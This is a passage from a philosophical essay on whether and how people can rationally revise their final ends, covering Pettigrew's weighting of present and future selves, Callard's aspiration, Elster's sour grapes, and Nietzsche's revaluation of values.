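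Even if a man knew exactly how he would feel as a father, he would still have to choose whether to judge the decision by his current values or by those he would acquire. Ullmann-Margalit's later article *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions someone who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. She asks whether the person he was or the person he became is entitled to say if he chose correctly.

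Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that cases like these pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice, because an event that follows from the person's choice transforms her. She distinguishes them from cases in which the choice itself transforms the person. Suppose neither competing nor composing seems better to the student, and she commits herself to composing. The commitment might make composing matter more to her before she has written any music. If that can happen, choosing and changing one's ends are sometimes a single act, and the separate-process view can't be true of every change.

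### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew came to this problem after struggling for over a decade with the decision of whether to adopt a child. He proposes that we think of a person as something like a company whose members are her selves at different times. The self who exists now is its chief executive and has to decide on behalf of all of them. She can use her own probabilities, since every self wants accurate beliefs and hers take account of the latest evidence. But the other selves could fairly complain if she used only her own utilities, so she should take a weighted average:

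Value of an option = (weight of present self × its worth to her) + (weight of future self × its worth to her)

The weights add up to 1, and a fuller version also includes past selves. Suppose the student is deciding whether to keep competing or switch to composing.

| Option | Worth to present self | Worth to future self | Value with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
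| Keep competing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Switch to composing | 4 | 14 | 7 | 9 |

With a weight of 0.7 for the present self and 0.3 for the future self, switching has a value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7, so she should keep competing. With equal weights, switching has a value of 9, so she should switch. The two options tie when the present self's weight is 0.6.

The student's future self has different values in each row of the table. If she switches, she will become a composer who values composing at 14, and if she stays, she will become a competitor who values competing at 8. The composer may value competing at only 1, but Pettigrew's rule leaves this number out of the calculation, so an option can't win simply by making a person despise the alternative. He therefore rejects the common thought "I'll be glad I did it", which compares the composer's 14 with the composer's 1.

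An option that the student's present self considers worthless can still score highest if it would make her wildly enthusiastic. Suppose a pill would leave her valuing only counting blades of grass. She would then value that life at 100, while her present self values it at 0. With equal weights the pill scores 50, far more than either musical career. To keep its score below 8, she must give her future self's valuation a weight under 0.08.

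Pettigrew thinks the weight of another self should depend on how closely she is connected to the present one, including through shared memories, beliefs and values. It also matters whether one self has benefited from sacrifices the other made. The grass-counter has almost nothing in common with the student and so gets very little weight. But the same rule makes any deep change harder to justify, including a change for the better. A cruel man considering whether to become kind would have to discount his kind future self for not sharing his cruelty.

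Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise for a career in music but has lost interest in it. She now wants to study physics, and she owes her university place partly to that practice. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to what her past self wanted, and ultimately that people who have benefited from their past selves' sacrifices are sometimes obliged to do so. On that view, the student may owe something to the seventeen-year-old who practised every day to win.

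The calculation averages utilities, which is meaningless without a common scale. The axioms of expected utility don't fix the units of a utility function, so they don't establish that the composer's 14 is on the same scale as the competitor's 8. If we halve the composer's numbers, switching is worth 5.5 with equal weights and is the worse option. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of setting a common scale.

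The result can also depend on how finely we describe the options, as Pettigrew shows with a prospective father who is thinking of adopting a girl called Sophie. If adoption is described only as becoming her parent, it is worth 2 to him now and to each of his possible future selves, while not adopting is worth 1. Pettigrew then divides adoption into two possibilities, that Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The father expects to grow fond of whichever he comes to think more likely, and some of his future selves will guess wrong. When he weighs every combination, giving his selves equal weight, adoption is worth 0 and he shouldn't adopt. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the options finely enough to include everything that any of the father's selves will ever care about. This settles the result, but it is very hard to do for someone who doesn't yet know what he will care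 about.

In this theory, a change of values is something to forecast, like a change in the weather. The student can use the theory to decide whether to set off such a change, but it provides no way to judge whether the composer is right to value composing so highly. Pettigrew accepts this because he is a subjectivist about value and doesn't think there is anything for her to be right about.

### Aspiration

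People who come to love music or their work have usually spent years trying to. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard holds that this effort is itself rational, although the person making it can't yet fully state her reasons. Callard rejects the view that a person makes a decision and then waits for it to change her.

Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value music. If the student already understood what was good about a symphony, she would not need the class. If she had no inkling of it, she would go only for reasons like pleasing a friend, and could stop once she had pleased him. Callard thinks the student's actual reason lies somewhere between these, and calls it a *proleptic* reason, from a Greek word for anticipation. The student goes because of the value she hopes to see better later, and she treats her boredom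 in the meantime as a sign that she still has something to learn. She may also need help from motives she already has, such as the promise of a treat if she stays awake until the end.

In Callard's account, someone working towards a new outlook already has some access to it, which counters Ullmann-Margalit's third step. The violin student might have taken a few composition lessons because she could tell her teacher heard something in the quartets that she couldn't. At first she worked mainly for his praise. After two years she heard some of it herself, and by then she had a reason to compose that she could not have stated at the start.

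If Callard is right, the process is still reasoning, but its standard of success differs from that of pursuing existing ends. It succeeds when the person comes to see a value that is really there. An instrumentalist will object to this standard. Someone who joins a cult may say that she doesn't fully understand the teachings yet, that her doubts show how much she has to learn, and that she hopes to become more like the leader. From the inside, this is hard to tell apart from aspiring to love music. Callard can say that the recruit is mistaken because the cult has nothing worth learning, but that reply depends on a judgement about what is valuable, which the instrumentalist says we can't reach by reason. Some signs may not depend on such a judgement. A music student can hear other pieces, compare teachers and give up the class, while a cult usually tries to prevent the equivalent. These signs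 help to identify bad teaching, though a free and well-informed person could still aspire to something worthless.

### Change without deliberation

The engineer William Powers described a process that involves no reasoning about ends. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he treated living things as hierarchies of control systems. A control system compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In Powers's *perceptual control theory*, most of these systems receive their targets from systems above them. When the violin student wants a phrase to sound mournful, that goal sets targets for the pitch and length of each note, which in turn set targets for the position and pressure of her fingers. If a string goes flat, her finger moves to correct the pitch, and the phrase still sounds mournful.

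This is a goal hierarchy in which the lower goals change all the time so that the higher ones don't have to. But nothing above the top level can change the targets there. Powers therefore added a second system, which he called the *reorganising system*, and which works roughly like this:

1. It monitors basic needs, such as nourishment and body temperature, whose targets are inherited.
2. When a need stays unmet, it begins to alter the hierarchy at random. It may change the connections between control systems or create new ones.
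3. If the need becomes less pressing, the alterations slow down, and the current arrangement tends to last.
4. If the need becomes more pressing, the alterations continue.

Some bacteria find food in a similar way. They swim straight while conditions are improving and tumble off in a random direction when they aren't. They have no representation of where the food is, just as the reorganising system has no model of which goals would be better.

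Powers's theory meets all three tests for a separate process, because reorganisation has its own inputs and its own standard of success and doesn't involve reasoning. The basic needs that drive reorganisation don't determine which goals a person ends up with. She isn't pursuing her body temperature when she takes up composing, and many different lives would keep her fed and warm. Someone who knew her needs in complete detail couldn't predict which of those lives she would end up wanting. This counts against a possible instrumentalist reply, that nourishment and warmth are the real final ends, like the deeper goals Stigler and Becker looked for, and that reorganisation is just a clumsy search for means to them.

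The theory has trouble explaining people who keep their goals while their needs go unmet. A hunger striker's body deteriorates every day, so reorganisation should change his goals faster and faster, yet some hunger strikers keep their resolve until they die. Powers could answer that random changes sometimes fail to produce anything that helps in time. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The theory also does little to explain changes like the student's, which happened while she was well fed and healthy, unless we add absorption in one's work to the list of basic needs.

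### Studies of people who give up goals

Psychologists have mostly studied more ordinary changes. In one early account, inspired by control theory, people feel an impulse to withdraw from a goal when they no longer expect to reach it. This is closer to judging feasibility than to random reorganisation, and it resembles Nozick's condition that one should drop a goal one has no way to achieve.

The largest recent synthesis, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025), combines 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. It distinguishes *disengagement* (letting go of a goal), *reengagement* (taking up another), and general flexibility about one's goals. It reports results as correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two things don't vary together.

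| Tendency | Wellbeing | Distress and similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | r = −0.03, not distinguishable from zero (11,732 people) | r = −0.12 (18,569 people) |
| Taking up new goals | r = 0.26 (6,400 people) | r = −0.21 (12,617 people) |
| General flexibility | r = 0.33 (47,005 people) | r = −0.27 (29,552 people) |

People who let go of goals more readily report somewhat less stress, anxiety and depression, but they aren't noticeably happier. People who find new goals are happier and less distressed. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people found a similar pattern, with wellbeing correlated at 0.08 with letting go and 0.19 with finding a new goal. These associations are modest, since even a correlation of 0.26 means that differences in taking up new goals are associated with only about 7 per cent of the variation in wellbeing.

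They also don't settle which comes first. Optimism and good moods are associated with taking up new goals, so happy people may find it easier to start again. Most of the main results hold up when the analysis includes only the studies that followed people over time or ran experiments, which are about 36 per cent of the total. But results vary widely between studies, and the review found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily. It rates the overall evidence as low to moderate.

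These studies are hard to apply to final ends, mainly because of what they measured. Most of the results on letting go and starting again come from the Goal Adjustment Scale, a questionnaire about how people usually react when they have to stop pursuing a goal. It doesn't measure whether they wanted the goal for its own sake. The review counts both finding a new route to the same higher goal and adopting a new higher goal as reengagement. A student who changes teachers after a failed audition could therefore get the same score as one who gives up music for the law. Final ends may also be harder to give up than the goals in most of these studies, because people find it harder to abandon goals that fit their interests and self-image.

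The studies offer only limited evidence about how people give up goals. Giving up a goal is associated with an "action crisis" (r = 0.36, from seven effect sizes), a period when setbacks pile up and a person begins to weigh the costs and benefits of continuing. People therefore probably deliberate to some extent in many of these cases. But people in an action crisis are also dejected, and a correlation can't show whether they stopped because of the weighing or the dejection. Results about wellbeing also can't show that someone had good reason to change her ends, since a campaigner who stops caring about injustice may well sleep better even if she had no good reason to stop.

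### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which form when people's wants adjust, without their noticing, to what they can get. He illustrated the idea with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Elster was arguing against utilitarians who measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him doesn't count as a loss on that measure, and a government could improve its record by teaching people to expect less.

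Adaptive preferences are a useful test case because they form without deliberation, yet most people think something has gone wrong with Aesop's fox, who comes to believe that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Hume could agree, since the fox's belief is false. For a case that is only about ends, we have to imagine a fox who still knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped liking sweet things.

An instrumentalist will struggle to say what is wrong with this fox, who has no frustrated desires and is probably better off than a fox who goes on jumping. She could criticise him if he had wanted to keep his taste for sweetness, but he may have had no view about it. His later approval of the change is not evidence either way. Governments sometimes "nudge" people towards a choice by changing how they present the options, and one proposed test of a nudge is whether the people it influences endorse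 it afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection to this test from Cass Sunstein and Paul, that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. The fox would pass the same test, and so would the man who was happy to have become boring.

Elster looked instead at how the preference came about. He contrasted the fox with someone who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have, as the Stoics advised. The Stoic tends to find more to like in what he can have, while the fox belittles what he can't. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as somebody lowers them, his dislike was probably only an adaptation to their being out of reach. Someone who has learned from living in both the city and the country that he prefers the country usually still prefers it when a city flat becomes available.

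Elster's test can miss adaptation in people who have lived with very few options for decades. They may not start wanting more when their options improve, because by then the adaptation has become part of their character. Their preferences would then look like the result of learning, although they never had the chance to learn.

The fox's fault is concluding that the grapes aren't worth wanting because it can't reach them. There is nothing wrong with its giving up, since abandoning an unreachable goal is often sensible. If the violin student injured her hand beyond repair, she could stop competing and still think that winning was worth wanting. She would resemble the fox only if the injury also convinced her that winning had never been worth anything, because her inability to win is no evidence of that.

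We can tell that a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is faulty without knowing the temperature, because it would give the same reading in any weather. Similarly, we can fault the fox's change of taste without deciding how good grapes are, because he would have turned against anything that hung too high, however good it was. So we can judge a process that changes ends without a full theory of which ends are best, even when the process involves no deliberation. We do need to assume that some things bear on whether an end is worth having and that others, such as the height of a branch, don't. An instrumentalist who denies this assumption can still describe how the fox's tastes changed, but she can't call the change a malfunction unless it frustrated something else he wanted.

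## Nietzsche's revaluation of values as a precedent

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) told a story about whole peoples that resembles the fable of the fox and the grapes. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he claimed that the nobles of the ancient world called themselves good because they were powerful, beautiful and happy. The people below them couldn't have these things and resented it. In time they came to see power and pride as evil, and poverty and suffering as marks of goodness. Nietzsche attributed this reversal first to Judaism and then to Christianity, and he thought that most Europeans still lived by the reversed values, even if they no longer believed in God. He wanted to examine these values and replace many of them, a project he called the *revaluation of values*.

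Nietzsche asked what compassion is worth, and anyone who cares about compassion for its own sake has it as a final end. His question is therefore relevant to whether a rational agent may revise her final ends, although he was writing about moralities and didn't ask that himself. If the regress argument is sound, his question about compassion has no answer.

### An unfinished project

In the sixth section of the *Genealogy*'s preface, Nietzsche calls for a critique of moral values that begins by questioning the value of those values. He complains that people have always taken it for granted that the "good" man is worth more than the "evil" one. He suggests that the good man may be a symptom of decline, and that people who live by his values may be making their own lives comfortable in a way that harms the future. Nietzsche says that we need to know how these values arose and changed to find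 out, and most of the book is about their history.

Nietzsche planned to carry out the critique itself in another work. Brobjer explains in *Nietzsche's Revaluation of All Values* (2024) that the phrase "revaluation of all values" refers both to a philosophical task and to a four-volume book that Nietzsche worked on from at least 1884 until his mental collapse. He finished only the first volume, *The Antichrist*. The phrase first appeared in print in 1886, but Brobjer found more than fifty notes on the theme from 1880 and 1881. In one of them, Nietzsche writes that before anyone can lay values on the scales, "the scale itself is necessary". He never published a full account of this scale, so readers have had to reconstruct it.

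They also disagree about what the revaluation was supposed to produce. Brobjer describes four interpretations. Nietzsche may have wanted values unlike any held before, or only a critique of the present ones. He may have wanted to invert present values, so that whatever people now despise would rank highest. Or he may have thought that values fall into two broad families, one that affirms life and one that denies it, and wanted Europe to return to the first. Brobjer favours this last interpretation, mainly because Nietzsche so often described past revaluations, such as Christianity's overturning of the values of antiquity and the Renaissance's failed attempt to restore them. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says of the Renaissance that "my question is its question".

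In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche tells conservatives that it is impossible to turn back in any sense or to any degree, which seems to count against Brobjer's reading. Brobjer replies that these conservatives wanted an older version of the same Christian morality, and that a few sections later Nietzsche praises a "return to nature", which he describes as going up, not going back. This reply is plausible, though Nietzsche also wrote about creators of new values without saying what those values would be. Brobjer expects the right interpretation to be something of a mixture.

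The interpretations differ in what they offer a person revising her goals. If the revaluation is only a critique, she learns that some of her final ends are doubtful but gets nothing to replace them. If Brobjer is right, she has definite alternatives that people have lived by before, such as pride, courage and self-reliance.

### The values on the scales and the scale itself

Nietzsche uses the word "value" in two ways when he asks about the value of values. Huddleston, in *Nietzsche's Meta-axiology*, points out that when Nietzsche writes of "values" in the plural, he usually means the ideals and codes of conduct that people have taken to be valuable. He can trace their history without endorsing any of them. The "value" of these values is what they are actually worth, and to judge that he needs some values of his own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nietzsche's Moral and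 Political Philosophy*, Brian Leiter calls these the *assessing* values, to distinguish them from the *revalued* ones.

On Leiter's interpretation, Nietzsche judges other values by their effect on the flourishing of the highest human beings, such as Goethe and Beethoven. One value he criticises on this basis is the belief that suffering is bad and that we should relieve it. He thinks suffering is valuable as a means, though not good in itself, because nobody achieves anything great without it. Leiter argues that Nietzsche was worried about what a moral culture does to people, not about what a moral theory strictly requires, so it wouldn't help for the theory to make an exception for the few people who need to suffer for their art. A gifted young composer who grows up hearing that pain is always bad will probably spend her energy on avoiding it and feeling sorry for herself. This causal claim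 could be false. Leiter suspects that Nietzsche was generalising from his own experience, since his most productive years were also the years when he was most ill.

Nietzsche's revaluation can't cover all values at once, because he holds the flourishing of great individuals fixed and judges everything else by it. Frankfurt similarly argued that people must already care about some things in order to deliberate about their final ends. Nietzsche seems to have noticed that he was keeping something fixed. In a preface he added to *Daybreak* in 1886, he says that the book withdraws its faith in morality "out of morality". He also never suggested that lying should rank above truthfulness, although he reversed many other Christian rankings.

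### Why a defender of the old values should accept the verdict

Suppose a nurse has devoted her life to relieving pain, and Nietzsche tells her that a culture of people like her will produce fewer artists like Beethoven. She might believe him and carry on as before, because she cares more about her patients than about great art. The philosopher Aaron Ridley called this the *authority problem*. Nietzsche's verdict rests on his own values, and people who are comfortable with theirs have no obvious reason to accept it.

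Ridley (2005) argued that a successful revaluation must meet two conditions. The people whose values Nietzsche is judging must be able to recognise the judgement as having authority for them, and the judgement must not misdescribe what they value. If Nietzsche told a nurse who values compassion for its own sake that it is an inefficient way to keep people alive, he would be misdescribing it as a means. She would sit with a dying patient even if it did nothing to prolong his life.

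Ridley then distinguished five forms of revaluation and argued that four of them meet both conditions. His disagreement with Leiter is about the first and the fifth:

- In the first form, the critic shows that something people value for its own sake leads indirectly to bad results, but they couldn't recognise these results as bad from within their own way of life. The argument about Beethoven is like this if the nurse sees nothing regrettable in a world without great composers.
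- In the fifth form, something people value for its own sake also leads indirectly to bad results, but this time they could in principle recognise them as bad. Suppose the nurse's ideal of selflessness stops her from noticing how much she enjoys being needed. If she values knowing herself, she can see this as a bad effect of the ideal.

Ridley attributes the first form to Leiter and rejects it because it leaves the authority problem unsolved. He thinks Nietzsche's main objection to morality took the fifth form. On Ridley's reading, morality makes people obscure to themselves, which prevents them from fully experiencing themselves as agents.

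Leiter (2007), in *Ridley on "Nietzsche and the Re-Evaluation of Values"*, accepts the description of his view but thinks he can solve the problem. He says Nietzsche was writing only for potentially great people who had absorbed a morality that was bad for them and wrongly believed it was good for them. Such a person already cares about her own flourishing. Once she sees that this morality is getting in the way, she has a motive to reconsider it, whatever she thinks about the flourishing of great people in general. Leiter also points out that even if this made Nietzsche's position unattractive, that wouldn't be evidence that Nietzsche held a different one. As for Ridley's alternative, Nietzsche often said that people need to be obscure to themselves to carry on at all.

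Leiter's solution works for only a few readers, by appealing to something they already want. The nurse has no reason to change unless she is a potential Beethoven herself. Nietzsche might not have minded, since he wrote that the ideas of the herd should rule in the herd but not beyond it. The solution also depended on Leiter's 2007 claim that judgements about what is good for a particular person are objective, which he has since qualified. In his encyclopedia article, he holds that, for Nietzsche, the effects a morality has on different kinds of people are an objective matter, but whether those effects are good or bad for them is not.

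Philippa Foot tried to give Nietzsche a larger audience. She noted that many people admire exceptionally independent and strong-willed individuals much as they admire works of art, and she took Nietzsche to be appealing to this reaction. The nurse may well feel some of this admiration. But Nietzsche also thought that the weak adopted their morality to hold back the strong. If he was right, many people will count it in morality's favour that it prevents greatness, even if they admire greatness.

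### The attempt to derive a standard from the will to power

Nietzsche could avoid the authority problem if his standard applied to everyone, whatever they value. Some interpreters think he found such a standard in the *will to power*, his name for a drive to grow, master things and overcome obstacles. In his notebooks, he wrote that if life is will to power, nothing in it has value except the degree of power.

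Richard Schacht defended an interpretation along these lines. He compared life to a game whose nature sets the standard for judging everything that happens in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this metaphor isn't an argument. All living things obey the laws of physics too, and nothing follows from that about what is valuable. The article also compares Schacht's interpretation to John Stuart Mill's attempt to prove that happiness is desirable because people desire it. That inference fails because people can desire things that aren't worth desiring. A better version of the argument would go like this:

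1. Something can be valuable for a person only if she is capable of wanting it.
2. The only thing people are capable of wanting for its own sake is power.
3. Something is valuable for its own sake.
4. So power is the only thing that is valuable for its own sake.

The first premise is close to Bernard Williams's claim that reasons must connect with what motivates a person. The second premise is the weak one, and Nietzsche probably didn't believe it. In *The Antichrist*, he says that the will to power is sometimes lacking, which would be impossible if nobody could want anything but power. When he reviewed his career in *Ecce Homo*, he hardly mentioned the will to power, which would be odd if he thought it was the basis of all value. His conclusion that only power has value appears only in notes he chose not to publish. In the most famous of his notes, he wrote that the world is will to power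 and nothing besides, but the editor Mazzino Montinari showed that Nietzsche had discarded the note by the spring of 1887.

A further problem remains even if the second premise is true. If everybody already wants power above all else, the humble monk wants it too, and Nietzsche can only tell him that humility is a poor way of getting it. The revaluation would then change people's means but not their one final end. The will to power would be a deeper goal of the kind that Stigler and Becker looked for, and it would face the same test. If a monk's fasting and a general's conquests both count as pursuing power, we can predict very little about what somebody will do from the fact that she wants power.

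Bernard Reginster interprets Nietzsche's will to power as a desire to overcome resistance while pursuing other things. A climber, for example, wants to reach the summit, but she would be disappointed if a helicopter took her there. Someone who values overcoming difficulties has to want there to be difficulties, so she can't consistently think of all suffering as simply bad. This is a revaluation from within, because it starts from something she cares about and changes her attitude to suffering. It gives people who would happily take the helicopter no reason to see suffering differently.

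Paul Katsafanas tries to include those people as well. He argues that every action aims at overcoming resistance, so anyone who acts is committed to this standard, much as anyone who plays chess is committed to trying to checkmate her opponent. Korsgaard similarly tried to derive the requirement to take the means to one's ends from what it is to be an agent. If Katsafanas is right, the nurse can't dismiss Nietzsche's standard, since nursing consists of actions.

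But it is hard to believe that every action has this aim. Somebody who takes the shorter way home, or lies down in the sun, doesn't seem to be looking for resistance. (The encyclopedia article also calls a critique by Huddleston trenchant.) The standard would also have trouble ranking ends as Nietzsche wanted. A secret policeman who enjoys breaking stubborn prisoners overcomes a good deal of resistance, and so does a doctor who treats a stubborn disease. If the difficulty is the same, the standard alone gives no reason to prefer the doctor's work.

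### Which part of a person does the revaluing

Someone still has to apply the standard, and Nietzsche often denied that a detached, reasoning self could do so. His fullest discussion is in section 109 of *Daybreak* (1881), which lists six ways to fight a drive that has grown too strong. A man who drinks too much could avoid occasions for drinking, or drink only at fixed times. He could drink until it disgusts him, or train himself to associate drinking with a humiliating thought. He could throw himself into demanding work, or fast to weaken his whole body, and the urge to drink with it.

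Nietzsche then says that the man has no power over whether he wants to fight the drive, which method he picks, or whether it works. This undercuts what sounded like a manual for rational self-control. The man's intellect is only "the blind instrument of another drive", such as a desire for peace, a fear of disgrace, or love. He thinks he is complaining about his urge to drink, when one of his drives is complaining about another. Hume had already made reason the servant of the passions, and Nietzsche adds that people mistake the winning passion for themselves.

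In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche applies the same idea to philosophers. He writes in section 6 that every great philosophy so far has been its author's confession and unintended memoir. He thinks a philosopher's morality shows who the philosopher is, meaning how his innermost drives are ranked. On this view, the violin student's decision that composing is worth more than winning mainly reveals that the ranking of her drives has changed.

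Scholars dispute how far Nietzsche thought this went. On Leiter's reading, he thought that conscious deliberation never causes anything, but accompanies what a person's unconscious drives and physical constitution bring about, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. The *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values* accepts that Nietzsche thought people overestimate consciousness, but adds that he also thought it transforms them profoundly. (John Richardson is a Nietzsche scholar, not the Henry Richardson who wrote about specification.) Even on Leiter's reading, Nietzsche thought that people's values affect what they do. He denied only that people freely and consciously choose those values. Leiter thinks this is why Nietzsche offers so few arguments for his own values and so often writes so violently. Such a style might change readers whom an argument wouldn't move.

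According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Nietzsche's Values*, John Richardson reads Nietzsche as holding that humans, like other organisms, have a basic kind of valuing in their drives and affects. If that is right, a person has no neutral standpoint from which to compare her drives, and whichever drive is strongest supplies its own standard.

Thinking is still useful on this view, because the drinker who fights his urge by connecting it with a humiliating thought has to find a thought that works. In section 6, Nietzsche also allows that some scholars may have something like a drive to know, which runs like a small clockwork without much interference from their other drives. If a person has a strong drive of this kind, the intellect that serves it has to follow the evidence. Her intellect could then serve a drive and still reason well, even about her own ends.

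In section 211 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, by contrast, Nietzsche distinguishes philosophical labourers, such as Kant and Hegel, who put existing values into order, from genuine philosophers, who create values. He calls the genuine philosophers commanders and lawgivers who determine where humanity should go and what for, and he says their knowing is a kind of creating. This seems to leave no room for a mistake, since a lawgiver who creates a value isn't trying to describe one that already existed.

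It is also hard to reconcile with *Daybreak*, where Nietzsche holds that nobody can even decide which drive to fight. *Choosing Values?* (Queloz, 2020) discusses two notes from 1887 that suggest how the two views might be compatible. In one, Nietzsche says that the new and stronger impulses must already exist before a revaluation, although under false names. In the other, he says that a revaluation succeeds only when people have new needs and suffer from the old values without being aware of it. Suppose the violin student had always been happiest working alone for hours at something nobody had asked for, and had always called this laziness because it took time away from practising for competitions. She would already have the drive, so a revaluation would only have to persuade her that what she called laziness was the best thing about her.

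On this account, the student's motive comes from outside her reasoning, and thought changes how she judges it. This is more orderly than Powers's random reorganisation because her new goal was already among her drives. But she may also have drives towards cruelty or idleness that have unflattering names. Nietzsche still needs a standard that gives him a reason to rename one drive and not another.

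### How Christian truthfulness undermined Christian belief

Near the end of the *Genealogy*, in section 27 of the third essay, Nietzsche describes a value that changed under its own standard. He asks what really defeated belief in the Christian God and answers that it was Christian morality. Written out in steps, his explanation is roughly this:

1. Christianity taught people to be truthful, and the practice of confession trained them to catch even their own self-deceptions.
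2. Over the centuries, they applied the same strictness to nature and history, and it developed into the conscience of the scientist.
3. They then found that they could no longer honestly treat nature and history as evidence of God's care, and gave up the belief.
4. Eventually they will have to ask what their commitment to truth is itself worth, and Nietzsche expects Christian morality to perish as a result.

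This case avoids the authority problem. The honest Christian doesn't need to care about Beethoven or power, because she rejects her belief by a standard she learned in church. Walter Kaufmann thought the whole revaluation worked this way. Brobjer reports that Kaufmann described it as the supposed discovery that our morality is immoral by its own standards. Brobjer thinks this description leaves out the values Nietzsche wanted to affirm.

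The first three steps don't yet involve goal revision. Losing faith in God is a change of belief, and anyone can agree that reasoning changes beliefs. Someone who gave to the poor only because God commanded it may stop giving when she loses her faith, but she has only given up a means of obeying God. Nietzsche thought that Christian morality itself depended on belief in God, and in *Twilight of the Idols* he mocked George Eliot and other English writers for keeping the morality without the belief. But someone who cares about the poor for their own sake can lose her faith and keep caring about them without inconsistency, as many people have.

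The fourth step is more interesting because it tests truthfulness, a final end for many people, by its own standard. A person committed to believing only what she has grounds for may ask what grounds she has for thinking that truth always matters more than a comforting illusion. If she has none, honesty requires her to admit it. She has then criticised one of her final ends without appealing to a further end that it fails to serve. The money pump, by contrast, shows that several of an agent's preferences conflict, but leaves open which one should change.

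It is less clear what she should do next. If the regress argument is right, truthfulness has no less support than her other final ends. And if she stopped caring about truth, she would also lose her reason for minding that her values were unsupported. She probably has reason to become less certain that truth is worth any sacrifice. If she did, an argument would have led her to a real re-ranking of her final ends.

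A defender of *Daybreak* 109 could say that this example is still a conflict between drives, in which the drive to truth has grown strong enough to oppose the others. That may explain why people gave up their belief in God. But it doesn't explain why Christian truthfulness led them to give up that belief and not, say, their love of music. To explain that, we have to mention that their evidence for God was weak, which is a reason for giving up the belief as well as a cause.

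### Whether anyone can choose new values in advance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics* quotes Bernard Williams as calling Nietzsche the greatest moral philosopher of the past century. Williams agreed that many of our values may not be helping us to live, but he denied that anyone could use this as a criterion for choosing new ones. In his words, whether to move towards a different set of values is "not a question for deliberation or practical reason".

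Queloz reconstructs the argument behind this remark. We could judge a future set of values either by the values we have now, which he calls evaluation *from here*, or by the future values themselves, which he calls evaluation *from there*. For example, a Roman senator might have to decide whether Rome should become Christian. Judged from here, conversion looks like a disaster, because the senator sees only that proud citizens will kneel before a man who died like a criminal. But later Romans will have to live with the new values, so their judgement seems more relevant. The senator can't make that judgement, because he doesn't yet have the ideas of sin and grace that they will use to think about their lives. Even if someone explained these ideas to him, he would learn only that Christians will approve of Christianity, which wouldn't make him approve of it himself.

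We are sometimes entitled to prefer our present values to our later ones, as Ulysses was when he had himself tied to the mast. He could explain that his later wishes would count for less because the Sirens would be causing them. Usually, though, the earlier and later selves can each explain why the other's values should count for less. In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates plans to give them away, and arranges matters so that he can't change his mind when he is older. Williams remarks that the young man may have a theory about how middle age corrupts people, but the middle-aged man will have a theory about how naive the young are.

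This resembles Ullmann-Margalit's problem about big decisions, but Williams adds that people can't make themselves value something by deciding to. They need to see what is good about it by connecting it with other things they value. Queloz borrows an example from Isaiah Berlin about people who worship trees. We could understand them if they thought the trees were sacred to a goddess, but not if their only reason was that trees are made of wood. So Nietzsche's lawgivers can't just announce a value and expect people, or even themselves, to hold it.

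Queloz considers a defence of Nietzsche that fits Brobjer's interpretation. If the revaluation only reverses how people judge things they already understand, they don't need to imagine unknown values. Everyone knows what pride is, and historians can study how people lived when they counted it as a virtue. But a value that worked well in one society may be ruinous in another. Williams called the failure to see this "Saint-Just's illusion", after the French revolutionary who tried to make eighteenth-century Paris live by the virtues of ancient Rome. Nietzsche knew about this danger, and says in *The Gay Science* that his contemporaries have too much historical sense to take over Roman antiquity as the revolutionaries did. But if the old values have to take a new form to suit modern life, people again have to imagine values that nobody has yet lived by.

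This is a strong objection to choosing an entire outlook at once, but it is less damaging to gradual change. Queloz accepts that people in a slave-holding society can recognise abolition as an improvement by values they already hold. A society could make many such changes in a row, judging each by the values it held at the time, and end up with values that its founders would have found incomprehensible. It could also experiment. Queloz replies that any good grounds for choosing an experiment come from people's present values, and that without such grounds the choice is arbitrary and only its results can vindicate it. That seems right, but people can still learn from an arbitrary trial if they examine the results honestly, as with Millgram's practical induction.

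### What the precedent supports

Each of the three views has some support in these passages. An instrumentalist can point out that Nietzsche usually judges a morality by whether it helps great human beings flourish, without proving that their flourishing matters. In *The Gay Science*, he even says that we now reject Christianity because of our taste and no longer because of our reasons. To that extent, he treats his own final end much as Russell thought everyone must. But his criticism of the nurse is instrumental reasoning from his own ends, and it becomes advice for her only if she shares them.

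A rationalist about ends can point to a note in the *Genealogy* in which Nietzsche says that philosophers must solve the problem of value and determine the order of rank among values. The history of Christian truthfulness also supports her, and is the best evidence in Nietzsche that people can criticise a final end without appealing to a further one. But that history shows only that a value can fail its own test. Such criticism doesn't apply to someone who has never cared about truth, or to Street's coherent Caligula, if his cruelty sets no standard that it fails to meet. Nietzsche elsewhere compares Christian and noble morality to two ways of seeing, and says that one can't refute a disease of the eye. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this could mean either that neither morality is true or just that arguments don't change anyone's mind.

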